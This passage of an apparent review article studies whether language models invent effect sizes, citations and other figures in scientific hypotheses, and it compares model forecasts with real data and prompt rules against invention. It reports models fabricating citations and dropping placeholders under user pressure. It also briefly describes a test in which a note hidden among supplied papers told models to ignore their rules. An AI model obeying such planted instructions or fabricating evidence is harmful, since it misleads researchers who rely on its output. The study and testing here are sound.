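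### Checking the reasons behind a hypothesis

An auditor can check the argument for a prediction even when the prediction itself can't be tested. Xiong and colleagues, who also made the TruthHypo test of biomedical relations, built KnowHD for this purpose. A language model splits the hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims. KnowHD then searches for relevant papers, entries in a database of known relations, or both, and a language model is used to classify each claim as fully supported by them or not. The hypothesis's groundedness score is the share of claims that are fully supported.

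When GPT-4o-mini answered from its training alone, KnowHD found support for 74% to 79% of its claims across question types. Adding retrieved papers raised that to between 83% and 85%. Better-grounded hypotheses were also right more often. On chemical and gene questions, with both papers and the database in the prompt, 61% of all the model's hypotheses were right, compared with 73% of those with groundedness above 80%.

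Choosing the best-grounded of five answers improved accuracy when the model had outside sources. Without them, a majority vote was slightly more accurate. Two experts compared 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses with very different groundedness scores, averaging 84% and 41%. They judged the better-grounded hypothesis more likely to be true 59% of the time, a modest advantage.

The score also detects invented numbers poorly. Suppose a model backs the serum X hypothesis with nine well-supported statements about inflammation and ageing, then adds the invented hazard ratio of 1.47. The hypothesis still scores 90%, because nine of its ten claims have support. An auditor looking for invented numbers would have to score the numerical claims separately.

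Auditors can also check citations. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether medical hypotheses were true and cited papers in support. Between 11% and 58% of the cited papers were valid, depending on the model. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in published work in 2025.

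Giving a model data does not guarantee sound reasons either. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, May, Greß and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro synthetic letters about lung cancer patients and asked for new hypotheses. An oncologist checked whether the letters supported the model's justification for each hypothesis.

| Letters supplied | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
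|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Five hypotheses per row provide only thin evidence for the decline. An exact test comparing the fully correct justifications with the rest gives a P value of about 0.048. The decline is still striking because the same model handled 160 letters well when it had a defined task. It extracted survival times and wrote code to analyse them, producing survival curves almost identical to the true ones. In a comparison of patient subgroups, its largest error in median time to progression was two months (26 instead of 28). The model may have been better at extracting specified facts than at keeping track of many letters while looking for a pattern of its own, but the study did not test this.

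Even a fully correct justification shows only that the letters support a hypothesis, and other language models had written those letters about fictional patients. The letters supported one hypothesis that linked a pair of mutations to severe bowel inflammation in patients on immunotherapy, but nobody had observed this pattern in real people.

### Nobody appears to have counted numbers in hypotheses

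No published audit seems to have listed the numbers in a set of generated hypotheses and tried to trace each one. The proposals collected for a benchmark called Lit2Test could provide some of the material for such an audit. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models for research proposals based on 200 groups of related papers, then compared the proposals in 1,200 blind pairings. Each proposal had to state an observation that would prove it wrong, where a threshold or an expected effect would naturally appear.

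The rates from agents' papers can't substitute for that count. An agent has results that it can misplace, but a model that proposes the serum X hypothesis without data has no files, so the finding that "four in five exist elsewhere" doesn't apply to it. Such a model could invent numbers outright at a far higher rate than agents do in their papers. The meta-analysis with unreadable tables suggests this, but it is a single case.

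The closest thing to a misplaced result would be a hazard ratio that the model reproduced from a study of another marker, but an auditor would struggle to prove where the number came from. Epidemiologists have probably published nearly every two-decimal hazard ratio between 0.50 and 3.00, so a search for 1.47 would find a match whether or not the model had copied it. Shifted numbers matched entries in the agents' files for the same reason.

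Invented references are easier to count than invented numbers because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. To count invented numbers, an auditor would first have to record what each number is presented as, because labelled forecasts and decision thresholds need no source.

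## Comparisons with real data: do model-supplied effect sizes carry information?

A ban on model-supplied effect sizes discards information that a researcher could have used to choose between hypotheses or plan a study only if those effect sizes resemble real effects rather than noise. Researchers can test whether they do by asking a model for numbers and comparing them with real data.

A number can be informative in one way and useless in another, so these comparisons have to score four abilities separately.

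| Ability | Question about serum X | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Is the hazard ratio above or below 1? | Share of signs that agree |
| Ranking | Is the effect larger than that of serum Y? | Correlation, or share of pairs in the right order |
| Magnitude | How close is 1.47 to the true ratio? | Average error |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Do ranges labelled "80%" contain the truth 80% of the time? | Share of ranges that contain the truth |

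If three treatments raise a test score by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicts gains of 4, 8 and 12, the model gets the directions and ranking right but doubles the size of every effect.

### Associations in a US health survey

Patel, Manrai and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to the serum X case in *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*. They used data on 80,000 adults from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a long-running US survey, to calculate 115,056 correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and phenotypes (measurable traits).

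They drew 1,500 pairs from these. A third had passed a strict significance test (the Bonferroni correction), a third only a more lenient one (based on the false discovery rate), and a third neither. A model prompted to act as an epidemiologist predicted the sign, size and P value of each correlation and rated the evidence for it. The abstract reports how often the signs agreed, along with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

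| Group | Pairs | Signs that agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rated the evidence high | 23 | 73% | 0.49 |
| Passed the strict test | 500 | 65% | 0.25 |
| Passed only the lenient test | 500 | 43% | 0.09 |
| "Borderline" | probably 500 | 12% | about 0 |

The "borderline" group is probably the 500 pairs that passed neither test. The model also rated 1,233 pairs as borderline, but the agreement counts don't add up if the 12% refers to those. A kappa of 0 means the 12% agreement was no worse than chance, even though it is far below the 50% expected from a coin toss, so there must have been a third possible answer, such as "no association".

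The predicted and real sizes of the correlations agreed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.21. If the values roughly follow a bell curve, a model with this rank correlation would correctly identify the larger of two randomly chosen associations about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher who used such numbers to pick the most promising of ten hypotheses would do only slightly better than by choosing at random.

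The signs agreed most often where the model rated the evidence high, which is encouraging, but 73% of 23 pairs is only about 17, and the 95% interval for that share runs from roughly 54% to 87%. The abstract names ChatGPT 4o in its objective and a version of OpenAI's o1 in its methods section, so it is unclear which model produced the results. Both models are now old. The abstract gives no accuracy figure for the P values, but it reports that 41% of the references the model cited were unverifiable.

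Newer models still have trouble recognising when no causal relationship exists. In *CausalNHANES*, Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) gave nine models 20 control scenarios, built from the same survey, in which the correct answer was that there was no causal link. Every model asserted one in at least one scenario. Because a single error counted as failure, the result doesn't show how common the error is, but it fits Bao and colleagues' finding that models rarely propose null hypotheses.

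### Experiments on people

Models rank the results of social science experiments far better. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered US survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4 simulated how people would respond under each condition, and the difference between conditions was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar correlation of 0.89 for GPT-4 on one large experiment, compared with 0.87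 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

These correlations aren't directly comparable with Patel and colleagues' 0.21. Effects in experiments can be positive or negative, so a model can achieve some correlation just by getting the directions right. The subject matter probably makes a difference too, since people write a lot about how others react to messages and very little about how most chemicals relate to most traits. Even among experiments, accuracy varies by subject. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports correct predictions for 78% of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, but difficulty with topics such as ethnicity and social norms.

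Here too, models predicted magnitudes less accurately than rankings. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a survey experiment on how people judge accuracy, but the sizes varied from model to model. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), a model predicted effects that were on average 13.2 times too large, although the experiments it was predicting were simulations run with language models.

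Simulated answers can look realistic and still give the wrong effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in a test of 11 climate messages and exercises. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as two regressions trained on real answers, but their estimates of the average effects were off by about 9 percentage points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Adding examples of similar respondents to the prompt made individual answers more accurate and the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Part of the problem was that the models tied beliefs too closely to actions. Their correlation was 0.11 in real people and 0.39 in simulated ones.

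### Clinical trials

A forecast of a treatment effect can be fairly accurate without depending much on the treatment. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, showed this with 878 comparisons from 655 registered trials. Claude Sonnet 5 read each trial's plan and predicted the difference in outcome rates between the treatment and comparison groups. It then repeated the predictions with the treatment's name and description removed.

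Compared with always predicting the average difference from earlier trials, the model removed 57.0% of the squared error when it could see the drug and 46.2% when it couldn't. The share of the remaining error that knowing the drug removed is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.462) ≈ 0.20

with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.31. For two smaller models the figure was 0.08, barely distinguishable from zero. These are lower bounds, because the disease and outcome often give the drug away. When Koyun asked a model to guess the hidden drug's class, it was right 45% of the time.

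The large model's predicted direction did depend on the treatment. When Koyun swapped the two groups in a slightly fuller version of the prompt, the predicted sign reversed in 86% of cases.

A hypothesis about an unfamiliar marker is like the version with the drug hidden. A model that knows nothing about serum X can still give a ratio typical of dementia studies, and the guess might be reasonably close. But it would be equally close for any other marker, so it gives no reason to study serum X in particular.

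None of these tests scored a predicted hazard ratio. HealthFormer, which isn't a language model, suggests what training on measurements might achieve. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) compares its predictions with 41 published trial results on outcomes such as blood pressure and body weight. The model predicted the direction of all 41 effects correctly, and 30 of the predicted sizes fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

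### Survival times and individual risks

For individual patients, the pattern is partly reversed: the model's average errors are competitive, but its ranking is weaker. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) turned cancer patients' records into short written descriptions. GPT-5.6-Sol used each description to estimate the patient's chance of survival at 21 points over ten years. The researchers compared its estimates with those of a random survival forest, a statistical model trained separately on each cancer and each of two patient groups.

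For lung cancer in the public dataset, the language model's survival estimates were off by 2.35 years on average and the forest's by 2.16. For prostate cancer, the language model had the smaller error (5.52 years against 6.58). Neither model was precise, given that the average recorded survival for the lung cancer patients was only 2.5 years.

The forest ranked patients better for all five cancers in both groups. Its advantage was clear even for prostate cancer, where it put 82% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 75% for the language model. A forecaster can have a modest average error by predicting a typical survival time for everyone, without identifying who is at higher risk. According to the paper's results table, the language model's survival probabilities also failed a calibration test for every cancer in both groups. This contradicts the discussion section,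 according to which they passed for two cancers at one institution.

Markus and Seinen (2025), in *Prognostic Risk Prediction using Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on five-year dementia risk in 30,985 Dutch patients. They compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small language model, with LASSO, a regression that discards weak predictors. In pairs of patients where only one developed dementia, LASSO gave that patient the higher risk 84% of the time, and the language model did so 74% of the time. For heart failure or stroke in people with diabetes, the figures were 78% and 68%. The language model's risks were also less well calibrated, covered a narrower range and often repeated the same few values. Some of the repetition may come from the prompt, which specified two decimals. Only 2.3% of the patients developed dementia, so most sensible answers would round to 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03.

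### Stated ranges and probabilities

Models usually make the ranges in their labelled forecasts too narrow, which makes the forecasts less reliable. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for population statistics such as the share of Americans with a given health condition. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, but more reasoning made no consistent difference. On NHANES questions about percentages, the models' median estimate was 18% when the true median was 40%. In Koyun's trials, 90% intervals contained the result 70% of the time for the large model and 58% to 63% of the time for the smaller ones.

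The interval widths carry some information. In the quarter of trials where the large model gave its narrowest intervals, its average error was 3.9 percentage points, compared with 9.8 overall. This may be partly because some of those trials measured rare outcomes, where any two groups would differ by only a few points.

Hobor and colleagues also corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. They took some questions with known answers, divided each error by the width of the stated interval, and found the multiple of the width that would have covered 95% of the answers. They then applied that multiple to the other questions. If the multiple were 3, an estimate of 20% with a stated interval 4 points wide would become 20% plus or minus 12 points. Coverage rose close to 95% in most cases. The correction requires similar questions with known answers, which a single new hypothesis doesn't provide.

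The probabilities that models assign to a hypothesis being true have the same weakness. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents EDB-Bio, a benchmark of 96,000 test cases built from published data on drugs, genes and inherited traits. Each case gives a hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, and the model states the probability that a withheld experiment supports the hypothesis. Half the hypotheses are true.

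GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 74% and 75% of the time. But their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), were no better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. An invented example shows how that can happen. A model that gives every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10% ranks them perfectly, yet its Brier score is

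(0.7² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.25

Training can fix much of this. Igoe and colleagues trained a smaller open model with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, and the best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and ranked 82% of pairs correctly. When they trained on two of the three fields and tested on the third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank hypotheses did not.

Models tended to state probabilities that were too low on EDB-Bio but were overconfident in the interval studies, so no single correction will suit every kind of forecast. EDB-Bio also supplies real evidence, which makes its task easier than producing a number without any.

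Models also often give round numbers from a small set. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which covers predictions about clinical trials, one model used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5%, and about 80% of the models' sample-size estimates were multiples of 10. If models can estimate hazard ratios no more precisely than this, a predicted ratio of 1.47 contains no more information than 1.5.

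Asking the same question many times, as suggested earlier for serum X, can produce consistent answers that are still inaccurate. When Zambrano Chaves and colleagues repeated their survival predictions three times, the answers for a given patient typically varied by 0.23 years, about a tenth of the average error for lung cancer.

### Forecasts as a starting point for analysis

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst states a belief about an effect before seeing the data, as a central value and a spread. The analysis then combines this belief, called the prior, with the data. A prior is one of the few places where a language model's forecast has a formal use, and researchers can measure whether the forecast helps.

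Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested priors from a small Gemini model on 18 public datasets selected by fixed rules. With 20 observations, the model's central values reduced prediction error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six problems, compared with the best standard method that starts from zero. They made little difference on eight problems and increased error by 9% to 57% on the other four. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one, because the errors were nearly identical across answers, and even across models from two companies.

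The spread was also the weak point in other tests. Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, found that models suggested the correct directions but that their spreads were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too wide. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) reports a more favourable result, in which model-supplied priors for side effects in a trial reduced the number of patients needed to train a statistical model from 328 to 262.

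Zou and Liu derive a condition for when a prior helps. In a simple setting, it improves an estimate on average, compared with using the data alone, if

δ² < 2τ² + v

where δ is the distance between the prior's central value and the truth, τ is the prior's spread (as a standard deviation) and v is the squared standard error of the data. A prior that is off by less than about 1.4 times its own spread therefore helps however much data there is. For hazard ratios, the calculation uses logarithms, and v is about 4 divided by the number of cases.

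| Prior for serum X | Helps at any sample size if the true ratio is between | If the true ratio is 1, helps only below |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 80% chance of 1.1 to 1.8 | 1.07 and 1.85 | about 93 cases |
| Invented result: 1.47 (95% CI 1.21 to 1.79) | 1.28 and 1.69 | about 31 cases |

The two have similar central values. The invented result does harm sooner because its interval implies about 400 cases of dementia that nobody observed.

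Zou and Liu also tested something close to the serum X case by replacing the variables' names with labels such as "feature_1". Claude Opus 4.7 then gave every effect a central value of zero and a wide spread, which amounts to answering "unknown". When they forbade zero as a default, the forced estimates had the right sign 52% of the time, about what chance would give. A request for a central value and a spread gives a model an acceptable way to express ignorance, unlike a request for the closing sentence of an abstract. This supports the earlier conjecture that whether a model invents a number depends a lot on the format of the request.

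### Remembered results

Published results may be in a model's training text, a problem known as leakage. A model that has memorized a trial's result will seem to forecast it, but this apparent skill will disappear when the hypothesis is new. In Patel and colleagues' comparison, the model's magnitudes were poor even though NHANES data have been public for years and leakage could only have made them look better.

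The best check for leakage is to use results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by then. Koyun's check was inconclusive. Telling Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, which drug was involved reduced its error by 10% in trials that could have leaked and by 1% in 217 comparisons that could not, but the interval for the difference ran from a drop of 24 points to a gain of 6. Sonnet 5 was too recent for any of the trials to serve as a check.

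Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also tested the model on a second group of patients, using private hospital records that no developer could have trained on. The model's average errors were again broadly comparable with the forest's.

Zou and Liu made up three problems from textbook formulas, such as the pressure drop in a pipe, so that no document could contain the answers. The small Gemini model gave every relevant variable the right sign and every irrelevant one an effect of exactly zero, but it got the magnitudes wrong. They also tested the model on 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for it to have seen. Its priors cut prediction error by 5.8% when there were 20 sales to learn from, but the benefit was gone by 100 sales. Models can therefore contribute information they haven't memorized, mostly about which variables matter and the direction of their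 effects.

A model can legitimately use general knowledge to predict a new statin's effect from those of older statins, as a pharmacologist would. A forecast for serum X has no comparable basis unless the model can name related markers.

### When to keep the number

A labelled forecast is worth keeping when the model can cite effects of the same kind, such as trials of similar drugs or experiments with similar messages, and when its past ranges have been checked against real results. Those checks must cover the same model answering similar questions, because accuracy and calibration both varied widely between models and subject areas. If past ranges were too narrow, a researcher can widen the new one, as Hobor and colleagues did. The forecast can then help rank hypotheses or serve as a cautious prior.

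Even a good forecast is a poor basis for choosing a study's sample size, and the smallest effect size of interest is a safer one. Models have tended to overestimate effects in experiments, and a team that plans for an effect larger than the real one will run too small a study, as in the earlier example of 1.47 and 1.20.

If there are no comparable effects or track record to draw on, the hypothesis should state only a direction. That direction provides some evidence when the exposure is familiar. If a marker's name gives the model no useful information, the predicted direction is no better than chance, and "higher" only specifies which claim the researcher has chosen to test.

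## Controlled experiments: telling the model not to invent

The most direct test would be to request the same hypotheses from models with and without a ban on unverifiable numbers, then count the invented figures in each set. Nobody appears to have published such a test. In the closest experiments, models wrote up results, answered medical questions or summarised abstracts. One experiment varied the restrictions in requests for new scientific ideas but didn't count numbers.

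The results vary widely. In one test, a set of rules stopped a newer model from inventing missing results. In another, a request to avoid inaccuracies made most models less faithful to their source.

### Results that the data do not contain

Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, came closest to testing a ban on invented numbers. Paper Pilot is a set of rules and human approval steps for writing scientific papers with a language model. The researchers tested a short version of the rules on two OpenAI models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2. They made up three small tables of results, on mapping floods, classifying land cover and estimating air pollution, and asked the model to write a Results section for each table with five findings, two of which the table could not supply.

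Six quantities were missing: a P value, a 95% confidence interval, a standard deviation across repeated tests, a processing time, the hours of computing used, and a ranking of the inputs by importance. Half the drafts were written with an ordinary prompt for an expert academic writer, and half with the Paper Pilot rules. A program checked every number against the table and simple arithmetic on its values, such as the difference between two scores.

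| Model and prompt | Missing quantities given an invented number | Missing quantities marked with a placeholder | Invented share of all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, ordinary prompt | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 68 of 329 (21%) |
| gpt-4o-mini, rules | 16 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 9 of 182 (5%) |
| gpt-5.2, ordinary prompt | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 49 of 387 (13%) |
| gpt-5.2, rules | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 211 (4%) |

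With the ordinary prompt, the models invented P values below 0.001 and processing times in milliseconds. In the eight cases where gpt-5.2 did not invent a number, it presumably wrote that the data lacked one, since the scoring allowed no other outcome. The result is encouraging for the serum X sentence, because a confidence interval makes that sentence look like a completed analysis.

The 60 cases cover only six quantities, repeated ten times each, and the 30 cases cover the same six, repeated five times each, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 60 or 30 different quantities. Jha and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0% to 11% for gpt-5.2 under the rules, but that calculation treats the 30 cases as independent, and the interval is a poor guide to how the model would handle other quantities. They call the result preliminary. The task was also easier than writing a hypothesis, because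 the model could see from the table that a P value was missing, while a model writing about serum X has no table to check.

The rules also led the models to write fewer supported numbers. Subtracting the invented numbers from the totals leaves 261 in gpt-4o-mini's ordinary drafts and 173 in its drafts under the rules, a fall of 34%. For gpt-5.2, the count fell from 338 to 203, or 40%. Some of this loss may be harmless, because the ordinary drafts may have repeated figures or calculated extra differences. But it fits the expectation that banning invented numbers makes models leave out some supported ones too.

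Two counts for gpt-4o-mini seem to conflict. Under the rules, it gave invented numbers for 16 missing quantities, but the program found only 9 invented numbers in the same drafts. Most likely, at least seven of the false answers used figures that matched something in the table. If so, the model put real values in the wrong place, as the research agents in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' audit often did, and a rule against inventing numbers doesn't obviously cover that mistake.

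### Five rules at once

The appendix to *Paper Pilot* prints the rules. The model may cite only the papers that the user supplies, "even if you are certain" that another exists. It must "never invent, approximate, or recall-from-memory" citations, author lists or findings. If the supplied papers don't cover a topic, it must insert a placeholder that begins with "TBD" and names the evidence needed. The remaining rules set a citation format and state that "Placeholders are acceptable; unsupported citations are not."

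Only the sentence about inventing is negative prompting in the strict sense. The other rules restrict the model's sources or give it something acceptable to write instead. Every draft under the rules received all five, so the effect of the prohibition alone on the fall from 60 to 16 is unknown, and it may have been small. Moon's small models abstained far more often once the prompt offered abstaining as a reply, which suggests that the placeholder caused much of the fall here.

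The printed rules don't mention numbers. The closest word is "finding", but both models still applied the rules to P values and computing hours. Models can therefore apply a general instruction about evidence to quantities it doesn't name. Because the experiment didn't test rules that mention numbers, it can't show whether mentioning them would help further or backfire.

The ordinary prompt is not a neutral comparison either, because it asked for polished, well-cited prose and let the model draw on any literature it knew, which may have encouraged it to fill gaps. Adding text to a prompt can also change the output for reasons unrelated to what the text forbids. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (Jaaouine and King, 2025), a pilot study of eight abstracts on yeast, found that repeating randomly chosen sentences from the abstract in the prompt brought the summaries'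 wording closer to the original.

### Later edits and an impatient user

A sound first draft can go wrong in revision. Jha and colleagues gave the models a suitably cautious paragraph and its data, and asked for a version "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". They counted a revision as drift if it added an unsupported number or promotional language, or removed a hedge.

With the ordinary prompt, all 45 revisions drifted. Under the rules, 19 of gpt-4o-mini's 30 revisions and 9 of gpt-5.2's 15 still did. Neither model added superlatives under the rules, whereas gpt-4o-mini had added 54 with the ordinary prompt. Both models still removed hedges, though gpt-4o-mini's removals fell from 96 to 29 and gpt-5.2's from 55 to 11. An edit that removes the label "my estimate" from a predicted hazard ratio turns the forecast into a reported finding, even if the number stays the same.

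Users can also get a model to drop its placeholders, at least when they stand for citations. After the model had marked the gaps in a literature review, a second message told it the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted real citations. gpt-4o-mini complied in 26 of 36 cases (72%) and gpt-5.2 in 2 of 24 (8%). When gpt-5.2 did not comply, it typically asked the user for a suitable paper for each gap. Neither model complied when the instruction to ignore the rules came from a note hidden among the supplied papers.

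gpt-4o-mini produced only four fabricated citations in those 26 cases, so most of what it added must have been real papers from outside the permitted set. Someone who demands a real hazard ratio for serum X leaves the model no such way out, because none exists. Jha and colleagues did not try the same pressure on numerical placeholders.

### A warning about false details

A model that treats the fictitious Serum X as a real marker has made a mistake before it writes any number. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of mistake in medicine in *Multi-model assurance analysis*. They wrote 300 short patient cases, each with a made-up detail, such as a nonexistent syndrome or laboratory test. Six models gave 5,400 answers to questions about these cases across the experiment's conditions.

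The models went along with the made-up detail in the prompt in 66% of answers under default settings and in 44% when the prompt included a warning. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next piece of text, made no significant difference. Removing the randomness will not help if the made-up detail makes a false continuation the most likely one.

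Medical Economics (2025) describes the warning as a one-line caution that the input could contain inaccuracies. It therefore tells the model where an error might be but does not prohibit anything. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, presents the warning as a practical way to reduce the risk. That is fair, but the warning is a poor safeguard on its own, since 44% of answers still elaborated on fictions when it was used.

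The equivalent line for a hypothesis would be "Some of the markers named here may not exist or may never have been studied." It would help someone who pastes in a list of candidate markers from an unreliable source. It would help less when a marker is real but unstudied, because the user's request contains no error and the model supplies the false number itself.

### When a request for accuracy backfires

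Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies seemed to make them overgeneralise more. They asked models to summarise abstracts from leading journals and checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the abstracts did. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described whole categories of people or things without a quantifier, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. One prompt only asked for a summary, while another included "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing".

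They gave both versions to six models with the same 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained a generalised conclusion.

| Model | Generalised summaries, simple request (of 100) | Generalised summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
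| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the accuracy prompt made generalised conclusions about twice as likely, with an odds ratio of 1.90 (95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). An odds ratio exaggerates the change in likelihood when an outcome is common, and in the counts above the overall share rose from 53% to 64%. DeepSeek accounts for 41 of the 71 extra cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The P value was 0.020, not far below their corrected threshold of 0.025. The results are good evidence that a request for accuracy can't be relied on, but weaker evidence that it generally does harm.

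Another prompt, which told the models to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference. Temperature did matter here, unlike in Omar and colleagues' study. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

This result may conflict with that of Omar and colleagues because the two instructions differed. Omar and colleagues' warning described the problem that they then measured. Peters and Chin-Yee's prompt mentioned inaccuracies in general, and a model may not treat a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an inaccuracy. The two experiments also used different tasks and mostly different models, so this explanation needs its own test.

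### Strict and relaxed requests for ideas

One experiment did vary the instructions in requests for new ideas. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 tasks, such as designing a tidal generator or a way to make artificial skin. They collected ten answers to each task and limited each answer to 70 tokens, or about 50 words.

The strict prompt told the model to stay within current science, propose something new while "avoiding unsupported speculation", make it useful, and be logically rigorous. The relaxed prompt dropped the demands about current science and rigour but kept the phrase about speculation. Two language models scored the answers and marked an answer as defective if it contradicted science, contained made-up claims or failed to address the question.

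The relaxed prompt lowered the share of defective answers in all six models, from 3.5% to 1.9% on average. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-14B, from 8.7% to 4.5%. The share of answers that the judges rated highly original, valuable and at least moderately feasible rose in every model, for example from 9.6% to 18.6% in GPT-4o. Average feasibility fell slightly in all six.

Both prompts forbade unsupported speculation, so the experiment cannot show whether such a ban is harmful. "Defective" also covers more than invention. The two defective answers that Yang and colleagues reproduce are off the subject, and one of them offers local government partnerships in response to a request for a levitating transport system. With only 50 words available, fewer requirements may leave more room to answer the question. The experiment does suggest that demands for rigour do little to prevent errors, but it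 gives no information about invented effect sizes.

Adding examples of good and bad answers to the strict prompt worked better than either prompt alone. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the examples reduced defective answers from 5.0% to 0.9% in GPT-4o-mini and from 1.3% to 0.1% in GPT-4o. The examples were chosen partly by the judges' scores, so part of the gain may reflect the judges' preferences. Still, a user who wants hypotheses without invented ratios could easily include one or two well-formed examples, with their placeholders.

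### A format with no room for doubt

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) found that prompt wording made almost no difference to how accurately DeepSeek-R1 named papers' authors. They gave the model the titles and years of 1,004 papers and asked who wrote them. For each paper, they combined the names from the model's list and the true list, and measured error as the share that appeared in only one. The error averaged 86.4% with a plain prompt, 86.2% with a prompt that stressed care and accuracy, and 86.8% with one that cast the model as a confident expert.

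All three prompts required a list of names separated by commas and nothing else, so even a model that followed the request to be careful could not reply "I don't know". The format also seemed to encourage longer lists. In the main experiment, the three models listed an average of 2.5 names for papers with a single author, and 2.3 of those were wrong.

A prompt that requires "HR = " followed by a value would likewise force a model to give a number for serum X, even if it didn't know one. Adding "be careful" to such a prompt would probably change little. Zhong and colleagues suggest studying how many of the errors would become abstentions if the prompt allowed the answer "unknown".

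### Why a ban can fail

Banning something requires naming it, which might make it more likely to appear. Peters and Chin-Yee offer this as a possible reason for their result. They compare it to "ironic rebound" in people, who tend to think of a pink elephant when asked not to, but they stress that nobody has tested the idea in models. Rana's experiment gives it some indirect support, because a small model often used a forbidden word when that word was strongly expected. A number is almost certain to come next after "(HR" in a sentence about risk, so a ban should be hardest to follow there.

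However, Jha and colleagues' rules named invented citations, and neither model fabricated any of the 168 citations it gave while following them. An instruction can evidently work even when it names what it forbids. Asking for a sentence with no brackets after it may still be safer, because it leaves the model nowhere to put an invented citation.

Vague wording is a more ordinary problem. A ban on "numbers you cannot verify" has no clear meaning for a model that can't search or consult a source. It could rule out every figure from memory, including well-known trial results, or allow any figure that seems familiar. *Paper Pilot* avoids this by limiting the model to material in the conversation, which the model can check.

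A looser rule, such as "only if you know it", requires the model to have some internal sign of what it knows. Zhong and colleagues found such a sign in two open models. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it began to answer and used a simple regression to predict how often the paper had been cited. The regression explained about 60% of the variation, compared with 13% for a prediction from the title alone. The models also named more wrong authors for papers that looked more obscure by this measure. These models therefore hold information about how well known a subject is, and an instruction could make use of it. But an instruction to be careful may not do so, since it changed DeepSeek-R1's answers very little.

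A ban can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. In their main citation test, Jha and colleagues asked for a literature review on six topics, supplied papers that covered only four, and required at least one citation for every topic. With the ordinary prompt, gpt-5.2 met the requirement partly by fabricating 34 of its 135 citations (25%). gpt-4o-mini fabricated none, but it broke the requirement by writing about all the uncovered topics without a source. The model that was better at following instructions thus invented more, because the supplied papers could not satisfy the requirement.

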